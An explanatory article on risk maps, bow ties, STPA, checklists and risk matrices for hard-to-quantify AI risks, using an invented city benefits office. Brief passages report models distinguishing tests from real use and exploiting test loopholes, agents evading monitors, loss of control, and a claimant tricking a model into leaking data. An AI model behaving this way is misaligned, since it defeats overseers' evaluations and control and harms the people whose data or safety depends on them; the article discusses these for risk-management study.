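# Risk maps, checklists and risk matrices for AI risks that cannot be quantified

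## What the three tools are for, and why some AI risks resist measurement

In a risk assessment, an organisation works out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether to accept the risk. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can often base their answers on measured failure rates. Nobody has such rates for many risks from artificial intelligence (AI), so assessors use tools that describe risks in words and rank them. A risk map is a diagram of how causes, events, safeguards and consequences connect. Its best-known form, the bow tie, has one unwanted event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards on the lines between them. A checklist is a fixed set of questions that a team answers at a set point in a project, sometimes with rules for acting on the answers. A risk matrix is a grid that gives each risk a priority based on its categories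 of likelihood and severity.

These tools predate current AI systems. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and suggested how companies that aim to build human-level AI could use them to assess catastrophic risks. They recommended all three tools, some more strongly than others, but added that such techniques are "by no means sufficient" without direct tests of what a model can do.

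### Identify, analyse, evaluate

The International Organization for Standardization's general guideline, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as harm. Safety engineers use a narrower sense, the possibility of harm, described by its likelihood (how probable the event is over a stated period) and its severity (how bad the harm would be). In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues prefer the narrower sense for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) because the first concern there is protecting people.

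ISO divides risk assessment into three steps. Its vocabulary standard, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines identification as "finding, recognizing and describing risks", including their causes and possible consequences. Analysis means trying to understand each risk and determine its level, which combines consequences with likelihood. Evaluation compares that level with criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. An organisation sets these criteria before the assessment starts, because if it set them after seeing the results, it could always choose criteria that the results meet.

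A companion standard, IEC/ISO 31010, rates how well each of 31 techniques suits each step of risk assessment. The ratings below come from the 2009 edition, which Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011). The last column gives the step under which Koessler and Schuett discuss each tool.

| Tool | Identify | Analyse | Evaluate | Koessler and Schuett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
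| Bow tie | Not applicable | Applicable to consequences, strongly applicable to likelihood and level of risk | Applicable | Analyse |
| Checklist | Strongly applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Evaluate |
| Risk matrix | Strongly applicable | Strongly applicable | Applicable | Evaluate |

The bow tie's blank under identification makes sense because someone has to choose the central event before anyone can draw the rest. The two sources contradict each other on checklists, and IEC (2019), the current edition of the standard, still groups them with the techniques for identifying risk. A checklist can be a list of known hazards that reminds a team which risks to look for, or a questionnaire that a team uses to make a decision by following a rule such as "any yes goes to the safety committee". Koessler and Schuett mean the questionnaire, which they value because it lets ordinary project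 teams evaluate routine choices that no committee would see but whose effects can add up.

### An invented case: the benefits office

The following example is invented. A city benefits office uses a language model, a program that generates text, to answer claimants' questions and to draft decision letters. A caseworker reads each draft and signs it. The office has identified four risks:

- The model gives a claimant wrong advice.
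- It makes more errors for people who write in some languages than in others.
- It discloses one person's data to another.
- The caseworkers gradually stop checking the drafts.

For the data leak, a bow tie would have the disclosure in the middle. The causes on the left might include a claimant who tricks the model into revealing a file, and a fault that mixes up two case records. The consequences on the right might include identity theft, or a violent former partner learning an address. A checklist could include a check before launch of whether the model can open files other than the claimant's own. A matrix would show the leak beside the other three risks so that the office could decide which to deal with first.

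Inherent risk is the level of a risk before safeguards are taken into account, and residual risk is the level after. Some AI laws attach duties to residual risk. The ISO vocabulary defines residual risk as the risk "remaining after risk treatment" but has no entry for inherent risk, so an organisation that uses the term has to choose its own baseline. The office could rate the inherent risk of wrong advice by assuming that no caseworker reads the drafts, or that caseworkers read them but nobody has tuned the model on benefits law. These two assumptions could lead to very different ratings.

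The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk", so any rating of it covers only the risks that somebody has identified. It also notes that safeguards, which the standards call controls, do not always have the effect that people intend or assume. At the benefits office, the main safeguard against wrong advice is the caseworker. If caseworkers stop reading, the residual risk rises towards the inherent risk, but the rating on file does not change.

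### Words, ranks and units

Qualitative ratings use terms such as "high", "medium" and "low". Semi-quantitative ratings number these levels in order and combine the numbers with a formula, for example by multiplying a likelihood of 4 by a severity of 3 to get a score of 12. Quantitative ratings estimate values in stated units, such as wrong letters per thousand or euros lost per year. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows all three. A developer may report a word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

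Standards Malaysia says full quantitative analysis may be impossible, or not worth the effort, when information is lacking or human factors have a large influence. It adds that a ranking by knowledgeable specialists may still be effective, but that assessors should explain every term and record the basis for every criterion. For example, "unlikely" could mean almost any frequency if no period is stated.

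Most word scales, such as minor, moderate, major and catastrophic, are ordinal, which means their steps have an order but no known size. An assessor using one can say which of two harms is worse, count the harms at each step, and find the middle rating. Averages are unreliable because they depend on which numbers the assessor gives the steps. Suppose the benefits office numbers the four steps 1 to 4, then rates three wrong letters in March 3, 3 and 3, and three in April 1, 2 and 4. March averages 3 and April about 2.3, so March looks worse. If the office numbers the top step 10 instead of 4, the steps stay in the same order, but April now averages about 4.3 and looks worse than March. The middle rating is 3 in March and 2 in April under either numbering, so March looks worse both times.

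Sums and products of ranks have the same weakness. An organisation can avoid it by defining the steps, for instance by making each step of likelihood ten times as frequent as the one below. The numbers then indicate relative size, but someone has to show that each risk belongs on its assigned step. Ziosi and colleagues warn that without that work, scores that are easy to compare and add up can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

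### One in a billion

In commercial aviation, risk can be measured as the probability of a failure per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures in the systems of large aircraft to be rarer the worse their effects are. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a major failure condition, which may injure passengers, should have an average probability of no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is one in 10 million for a hazardous condition, which involves serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people, and one in a billion for each catastrophic condition, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

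British regulators derived that last figure for Concorde in the 1960s and the certification work that followed. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways of failing catastrophically and shared the allowance equally among them:

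10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

So the threshold is based on an accident record, a rough split of causes and a round number. No test flight could confirm it, because a single aircraft would need to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components, usually assuming that the failures are independent, and then look for common causes that would make that assumption false.

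The FAA does not rely on the probability limit alone. A design that meets the limit can still fail to comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and the rule also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. The agency exempts certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from the probability rule, because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For highly integrated or complex systems, which cannot be tested exhaustively, it accepts a disciplined development process that is stricter when a malfunction would be more severe. A large AI model is more like these exceptions than like a hydraulic pump.

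AI also lacks the kind of record that the British regulators started with. Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a count of hours, and for AI both are patchy. Ziosi and colleagues describe the public incident collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as voluntary and hard to combine. Figures on where and how people use AI models, the closest equivalent of flight hours, often come from surveys and companies' own reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report found that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

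### Four obstacles to measurement

Better reporting would fix part of this. Other difficulties go deeper, and one risk can run into several of them.

A catastrophic loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing great damage, has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues say that loss of control is hard to estimate because there is no relevant historical data. Even a record with no failures is limited evidence of safety. If the benefits office sends 3,000 letters without a leak, and each letter had the same independent chance *p* of leaking, the probability of that clean run was (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is above 5% for any *p* below about one in 1,000, so the clean run is evidence against frequent leaks but doesn't rule out rare ones. The same calculation can't be done for loss of control, because there is no agreement on what would count as one trial. Standards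 Malaysia lists two other ways to estimate a probability without historical data. Analysts can build the figure up from the failure rates of parts, as in aviation, or they can ask experts in a structured way. A language model has no catalogue of parts with known failure rates, so analysts have to ask experts.

Other outcomes are missing from the list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central limit on analysing frontier AI is that analysts cannot fill in the set of possible catastrophes to which they might assign probabilities. Standard probability theory presupposes events that people can describe and tell apart. A doctor who worries about a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and needs only its frequency. Someone who worries that a model will help to make a biological weapon has to ask what the weapon would be and how an attacker would use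 it before asking how often that might happen. Ordinary use is also open-ended, because people find applications and ways of prompting that the developer never considered. An analyst can add a line for "anything else" so that the probabilities sum to one, but that line has no severity and no safeguard applies to it.

Some harms also lack a common unit. The benefits office could measure exactly how much more often the model errs for Somali speakers than for English speakers, but it would still have no scale for weighing that gap against a leaked medical file or the humiliation of a claimant whom a machine wrongly accuses of fraud. Harms to rights, dignity and trust all raise this problem. Ziosi and colleagues observe that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly even in words or ranks, so giving up numbers does not remove the difficulty. Courts put sums of money on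 such injuries when they award damages. A city could set similar amounts, but that would be a choice about values, which more data could neither confirm nor correct.

Finally, the system being assessed may change. What a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it, and developers keep improving models after their initial training. Carpenter and colleagues recount a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack; access to a language model made little difference to their plans. During 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. These findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different models and different tests, but anyone still relying on the RAND result a year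 or so later would have been relying on the wrong model. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers also adapt, and one who learns which requests a filter blocks will try others. Bengio and colleagues add that models, unlike aircraft parts, increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release even if nothing changes afterwards.

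### "No data yet" and "not measurable"

Some AI risks may be hard to measure only because the field is young. Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors and regulators needed more than a century to build the shared vocabularies, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make the harms of drugs countable. Now a laboratory test can detect a case of liver damage, which is entered in the patient's record and counted with thousands of others. Many AI harms, such as wrong advice, fraud and unequal error rates, are plausibly at an early stage of the same process, because they have instances that someone could define, find and count.

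The comparison applies to fewer AI risks than it seems to. Doctors could count cases of liver damage because it kept happening to separate patients and looked much the same each time. A catastrophe that happens once can't be counted this way, and waiting for enough cases would mean accepting more catastrophes. Assessors can keep adding to a list of possible outcomes without being able to show that it is complete. When harms share no unit, people need to agree on what matters and how much, and no reporting system will produce that agreement. Changing systems are an intermediate case, because data on them exist but go out of date. Whether the data remain useful depends on how fast assessors can renew them.

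The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in 1921. He used "risk" for situations with measurable probabilities, such as a throw of dice or a fire in one of many thousands of insured houses, and "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. ISO's "risk" includes both, and much of what people call AI risk would be uncertainty in Knight's sense. Some AI risks involve what Carpenter and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from John Kay and Mervyn King, call "radical uncertainty", in which the list of possible events is itself incomplete. Not everyone accepts Knight's distinction, since a person can always state a personal probability by naming the odds at which they would bet.

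The benefits office faces some risks that it could measure with more data and others that resist measurement. For wrong advice, a specialist could recheck 500 letters a month and report an error rate with a margin of error. Sorting the same letters by language would measure the gap between groups, but the city would still have to decide how much unfairness to tolerate. Leaks caused by ordinary software faults might occur at a stable rate, while leaks provoked by an inventive claimant depend on tricks that nobody has tried yet. To test whether caseworkers still check the drafts, a manager could insert deliberate mistakes and count how many are corrected. But caseworkers who hear about the test may read more carefully for a while, so the result could overstate how carefully they usually check.

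## Mapping causes, safeguards and consequences

"Risk mapping" has several meanings. Safety engineers use it for drawing causal diagrams such as the bow tie. Bengio and colleagues use the word similarly when they describe threat modelling as mapping how AI risks may materialise. Managers often call a coloured risk matrix a "risk map" or "heat map", although it has no arrows and doesn't show why a risk belongs in its cell. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "map" for a stage in which an organisation finds out where an AI system will operate and whom it could affect.

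### NIST's MAP function

MAP is one of four functions in NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, alongside GOVERN, MEASURE and MANAGE. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides MAP into five categories, which contain 18 outcomes. A team first establishes what the system is for, who will use it, which laws and norms apply, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. It then describes the system's tasks and the limits of its knowledge. Next it compares the expected benefits with the financial and other harm that errors could cause, and defines how people will oversee the system. The fourth category covers the risks of every component, including software and data from outside suppliers. The fifth covers effects on individuals, communities and society. The team has to document how likely and how large each effect is, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports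 or feedback from outsiders.

After this work, the team should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. If the team goes ahead, it starts measuring the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure.

At the benefits office, MAP would involve finding out which languages claimants write in, what the model's supplier does with their messages, and who checks the drafts. NIST also recommends consulting people outside the organisation, including communities the system may affect. A domestic-violence charity, for example, might point out that a leaked address can be far more dangerous than a leaked bank balance.

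NIST's MAP function does not require a diagram, so the office could describe the supplier's model, the caseworker's check and the claimant's lost money in three separate documents without tracing how one leads to another. But NIST warns that people in charge of one part of an AI system's lifecycle often cannot see the other parts, and that the connections between parts make effects hard to anticipate. Causal maps and bow-tie diagrams show these connections.

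According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That could affect the MAP outcome that calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish the context. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in which SI stands for "super intelligence". Its graphic includes the same four functions.

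### Causal maps

In causal mapping, a group draws the events that bear on a problem and the influences between them. Koessler and Schuett illustrate the steps with a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid:

1. The group lists relevant events, such as missed deadlines, a rise in energy prices, or tenants not signing up.
2. It clusters them, for example under suppliers, tenants and project management.
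3. It draws an arrow wherever one event influences another. In this project, all three of those events could push up costs.
4. It looks for central events and for loops.

An event with many incoming arrows has many possible causes, and one with many outgoing arrows may be a good place to intervene. A loop is a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point. To work out a loop's effect, the group can mark each arrow with a plus if the two things it connects rise and fall together, and with a minus if one falls as the other rises. A loop with an even number of minus signs (including zero) reinforces any change, while a loop with an odd number counteracts it, as a thermostat does. An ordinary causal map has no numbers on its arrows, so it cannot show how fast a loop runs or which of two opposing loops is stronger. Some maps attach probabilities to their arrows.

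In an early use of the method on AI, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) mapped milestones on the way to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly, to find out which could serve as warning signs. Koessler and Schuett report that the map suggested three abilities might be particularly important enablers: forming internal representations, memory, and accounting for things that a system cannot observe. An ability that enables many others is a useful warning sign because progress on it may come before progress on the others. The map is now mainly of historical interest because AI has moved a long way along the path it describes, and anyone relying on such a map has to keep updating it.

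Koessler and Schuett also suggest causal mapping for competition between AI companies, where each company's decision changes what the others do. They cite Losi's 2023 map of efforts to regulate AI, in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation.

### A bow tie for leaked data

To draw a bow tie diagram, a team starts with a single unwanted event. It adds the causes and the preventive safeguards that could stop them, then the consequences and the reactive safeguards that could limit the damage. More detailed versions also include the conditions that could weaken each safeguard, measures against those conditions, and the routine work that keeps safeguards effective, such as maintenance, training and audits.

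The table sets out a bow-tie diagram for a data leak at the benefits office. Its rows, from top to bottom, follow the diagram from left to right.

| Part of the bow tie | Safeguard on the line | What could weaken the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: a claimant tricks the model into revealing another person's file | The model can open only the file of the claimant who has logged in | A developer widens the model's access for a test and forgets to narrow it again |
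| Cause: a software fault mixes up two case records | A program compares the name and address in each draft with the case file | Two relatives share a name and an address |
| Cause: a caseworker pastes one claimant's details into another's letter | The caseworker rereads the letter before signing it | The caseworker has 60 letters to sign that day |
| Event: the office discloses one person's data to another | | |
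| Consequence: identity theft | The office warns the victim and issues new reference numbers | The recipient doesn't report the leak |
| Consequence: a violent former partner learns an address | The office calls the victim and arranges emergency housing | The former partner doesn't report the leak |

The table shows a weakness on its right-hand side. Both reactive safeguards depend on the office learning about the leak, which a violent former partner has every reason to hide. Even if the office does find out, it can't make anyone forget an address. The best protection is therefore on the left-hand side, where the office could give the model no access to the addresses of people in danger. The Cabinet Office's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a UK government web guide, suggests this kind of data minimisation as one treatment for privacy risks.

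Companies already use similar safeguards. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that use software tools and take several steps towards a goal on a user's behalf. The developers drew bow-tie diagrams of risks in their own products. Some gave the agent the same data permissions as its user, and some replaced personal information with dummy data. Many of their safeguards made the product less of an agent, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring a person to approve its actions. One developer said that the tools lose value the more a team limits them.

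A bow tie diagram does not show how well its safeguards work. Standards require assessors to consider whether a safeguard could fail, but Ziosi and colleagues find the evidence on safeguards for frontier AI severely limited, because many are new and some have no sustained record in real use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an illustrative bow tie whose central event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Its reactive safeguards include internationally coordinated shutdown protocols and human oversight. The shutdown protocols need agreements between states, yet they look the same on a diagram as a firewall in daily use. Human oversight would already be largely lost once the central event occurred.

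Bow ties can also help attackers. A hostile claimant could learn from the right-hand column of the leak table when to try and what to look for. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to protect some bow ties very well, but this makes it harder to share them with outsiders who might correct them.

### The loop behind unchecked drafts

The risk that caseworkers gradually stop checking does not fit a bow-tie diagram. Suppose the model makes five errors in every 100 drafts throughout the year. In January the caseworkers catch four of the five, and one reaches a claimant. By June they are reading faster and catch only one, so four reach claimants. The manager, who sees only the number of corrections, sees it fall from four per 100 drafts to one and concludes that the model has improved, when in fact four times as many errors are reaching claimants.

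The caseworkers draw the same conclusion from their own experience:

less checking → fewer errors found → more trust in the drafts → less checking

A second loop runs through the manager:

less checking → fewer errors found → higher daily quotas → less time per draft → less checking

Both loops reinforce themselves. The second does so because it has an even number of minus signs, one where finding fewer errors leads to higher quotas and one where higher quotas leave less time per draft. Another loop works in the opposite direction. Less checking means more wrong letters, which lead to more appeals, which should prompt more checking. But an appeal can take months, and a claimant who doesn't know that the letter is wrong won't appeal.

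A bow tie can't show these loops because its lines run only from causes through the event to consequences. The office could add "staff become complacent" as a condition that weakens the caseworker's check, but the diagram still would not show that the complacency comes from the check appearing to succeed. That connection matters for choosing a remedy, because telling staff to be careful leaves both loops in place. Planting deliberate mistakes helps more, because the manager can't mistake a drop in the share of them that caseworkers catch for an improvement in the model.

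### Harm without a broken part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that a system can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller (a person or a machine) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. An accident can happen when the action doesn't suit the state of the process.

*From Silos to Systems (2024)*, a guideline that adapts STPA to AI, applies the method's four stages to COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, with its controllers, actions and feedback. Third, they ask whether each action would be unsafe if omitted, taken in the wrong circumstances, taken too early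 or too late, stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

In an aviation example from Koessler and Schuett, the unsafe action is that the crew fails to brake by hand when the autobrake brakes too little during a landing. One possible explanation is that the anti-skid system briefly reduces the wheel-speed signal to zero. The controllers can then be wrong about what the aircraft is doing, even though no sensor has broken.

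At the benefits office, the loss would be a claimant going without money the city owes them, and the hazard would be a letter with an error that nobody has looked for. The manager controls the caseworkers through quotas, and the caseworkers control the letters by correcting and signing them. Signing a draft without comparing it with the case file is an unsafe action. This can happen even when the model has exactly the error rate its supplier promised, the caseworkers meet their quotas, and the manager responds sensibly to the monthly figures. The feedback is defective because the manager receives a count of corrections but not of errors.

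Several recent works apply STPA to loss of control over AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control (2025)* identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because an AI system may act much faster than the people controlling it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They decided against bow ties because these need an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

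In their model, a safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent. One unsafe action they found is shutting it down only after the agent has produced something dangerous. The team may have seen the need to act but lost time getting approval, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. A bow-tie diagram would show the shutdown command as a safeguard, and the command would pass a test even though the team might issue it too late.

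Carlucci and colleagues also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. One pattern they derived resembles the caseworkers' loop. The agent writes code, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads it as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's own judgements, so they become less able to catch its biases. In another pattern, safeguards weaken together. Staff grant more exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review a growing volume of code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety. Replacing the model could have a more sudden effect, because the monitoring would still be set for the old one.

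A company would have to check these candidate findings. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of the patterns occurs, and they declined to rank them. They accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitors, which is one of the main worries about loss of control, would violate that assumption.

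The analysts also used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, and say this may have skewed what they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser? (2026)* addresses this problem by applying STPA to AI-assisted safety-analysis tools. In that analysis, the controllers include the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. If such a tool leaves out a hazard and nobody notices, the engineers who rely on it may never design a safeguard against that hazard.

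STPA takes far longer to learn and carry out than a bow tie. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend starting with bow ties and using STPA for the complex issues. The benefits office could follow that advice by drawing a bow tie for leaks and reserving STPA for the caseworkers' checks.

### From the map to the risk register

Organisations usually manage risks with a risk register rather than a diagram. The register lists each risk with its rating, owner, safeguards and status. Ziosi and colleagues add that it should state the assessment's scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify risks, and each change over time, so that an auditor can trace where an entry came from.

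Two of the benefits office's entries might look like this before the office rates them with a matrix:

| Field | Data leak | Unchecked drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The office discloses one person's data to another | Caseworkers sign drafts without checking them |
| Causes | Tricked model, mixed-up records, pasting error | Time pressure, overconfidence |
| Safeguards | Access limit, matching program, caseworker's check | Training, planted mistakes |
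| Owner | Head of IT | Head of casework |
| Status | Open, next review in March | Open, next review in March |

The leak's bow tie has three causes and two consequences, so there are six routes from cause to harm. The register reduces them to one entry that will get one rating, although identity theft and a violent attack differ greatly in severity. The bow tie also shows that each safeguard covers a different cause, so a claimant who gets round the access limit may meet no further obstacle. In the register entry, the same safeguards look like three layers of protection.

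The table also omits the connections between its entries. The caseworker's check guards against both leaks and wrong advice, and the second entry describes how that check could fail. Someone reading the entries separately would not see that one failure would weaken several defences at once. "Time pressure" also leaves out the loop, in which the manager's own figures are driving up the quotas.

The office could preserve some of this information by numbering each safeguard, reusing that number wherever the safeguard recurs, and noting which cause it covers. It could also attach a dated copy of the map to each entry. This takes more work, and the two documents will stop matching unless someone updates both.

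The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit (2026)* puts listing risks before mapping their causes. A project team works through questions under nine headings, including fairness, security and finance, and records the risks it finds in a workbook or an existing register. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the service and with a central AI risk team in the science and technology department. The central team is preparing common scenarios and mapping their causes. The shared logs are meant to help it choose the risks for which causal maps and new treatments would benefit departments most.

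This arrangement could spare a small project from drawing its own maps, and the central team might notice that several departments depend on the same supplier. But what the team maps depends on what departments have logged and how they described it. If one department writes "poor accuracy", another "staff training" and a third "complaints", the central team may not realise that caseworkers in all three have stopped checking.

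Entries may lose more detail as they move up an organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how registers of technology risks can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, which gives senior leaders one view of very different risks. But by the time the entry for the leak reaches the city's leadership, it may be part of a line labelled only "data protection".

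### Whether maps reveal new risks

Advocates of mapping hope it will uncover risks that people would otherwise miss. Koessler and Schuett caution that a bow tie may often only make explicit what the people who draw it already know. If so, mapping may still help people communicate, but a finished map is not evidence that anyone has looked for less obvious risks.

The IBM interviews can't settle the matter, because they used bow ties to collect safeguards, and each developer drew one for a risk that the team had already tried to reduce. But the interviews do indicate what a group of developers might leave out. Of the 35 developers, 19 raised inaccurate output and 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace. Lee and colleagues found that the developers paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Developers with these priorities might list lost customers and failed tasks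 on the right-hand side of a bow tie and omit harm to people who never use the product.

The same interviews also suggest that recording what developers already know is useful. The AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that combines risks from several frameworks, did not fully cover three of the ten agent risks that the developers described. One of the three was that small errors accumulate as an agent passes work from one component to another. The developers knew about these risks from building the products, and a team that relied only on the catalogue could have overlooked them.

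Carlucci and colleagues provide better evidence that this kind of analysis can discover gaps. They examined companies' published safety frameworks using a related method, system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which requires every control action to have a controller and feedback. They found a named controller with the authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with the authority to reduce it. They didn't need to suspect this gap beforehand, because analysts using STECA have to look for missing counterparts. A company may well have given someone the authority to reduce deployment without publishing the fact, so the finding would need to be checked with the company.

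Researchers disagree about whether STPA and related methods find more than other methods do. STPA's inventors say it has identified more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that it may find different causes rather than more of them, and they recommend it as a complement to other techniques. Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings, but such tests are easy to improve on because they do not examine approval procedures or staffing. A stricter trial would give the same system to two equally experienced teams, one using the method and one holding an open discussion, and compare the risks they found. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran such a trial.

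A map can reveal something new even if every arrow on it was already known to someone. At the benefits office, an engineer may know that the next version of the model will write more fluently, and a caseworker may know that she reads closely only when a draft sounds odd. Once both facts are on the same map, the office can see that the new version may remove the cue that prompts her to read closely. The office would probably have missed this if the engineer had drawn the map without her.

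What a map can show therefore depends heavily on who helps to draw it. A charity worker can point out the danger of a leaked address, and a claimant can explain why people don't appeal. No contributor can add a trick that no attacker has thought of yet, and a risk missing from the map will usually be missing from the final record too.

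## Checklists and questionnaires

Unlike a causal map, a checklist has questions written in advance. If one of them asks about leaked addresses, a team has to consider that risk even if it never meets the domestic-violence charity. However, the people who write the questions have usually never seen the project.

### How a checklist is built

Whoever writes a checklist has to decide when a team must complete it, what the questions are, who answers them, who reviews the answers and what action each answer requires. The benefits office could require the checklist after any change to the model, its instructions or the files it can open. The head of casework and an engineer could answer together, since neither knows enough alone, and someone from another department could compare their answers with the evidence. Unless some answers require action, the checklist only produces a record. For example,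 if the model can open files other than the logged-in claimant's, the office might keep it off until an engineer fixes the problem.

Some checklist questions confirm a known step, such as whether an engineer has deleted the test account, and a reviewer can look up the answer. Others prompt judgement about harms that nobody has identified yet, such as who would suffer if a letter was wrong and no one noticed. A reviewer can't look up the answer to these, and the benefit comes from the thinking and arguing that go into it. Checklist writers often phrase a prompt for judgement as if it were a confirmation. For example, a team can honestly answer yes to "Have you considered the effects on vulnerable groups?" after half a minute's thought.

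### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has built an approval process around a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, a federal department must complete the assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about a client. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists eligibility for a benefit or for entry to Canada as examples of such decisions. The government amended the directive in June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting NIST's approach to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

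A department answers the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It then publishes the final results on a government website, reviews them on a schedule and updates them when the system's functions or scope change.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (safeguards), up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The directive does not bind cities, but the tool has an open licence, so the benefits office could use it voluntarily. The table lists the six risk areas, with examples from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The office and its scores are invented.

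| Risk area | Questions | An example of what the team answers | Maximum score | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | Could the system attract fraudsters? | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | Is there a non-automated alternative if it goes down for a long time? | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | Will it be difficult to interpret or explain? | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | Which fields does the decision concern, such as health or social assistance? | 8 | 1 |
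| Impact | 20 | Can the department reverse the effects of a decision? | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | Are there biases in the training data? | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | | **169** | **90** |

The raw score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. The office scored 90 out of 169, or about 53%, which puts it in Level III, "high impact". The next table gives the main duties for each level from the directive as it stood in April 2023.

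| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A person | A person |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
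| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, testing the system and telling people how to challenge a decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to extend notice and training to Level I and to require an assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II, but left the rule on final decisions unchanged in substance. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the June 2025 amendments as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring.

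The 41 mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for other safeguards such as audit trails, privacy protection and ways to appeal. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if a project earns at least 80% of those points.

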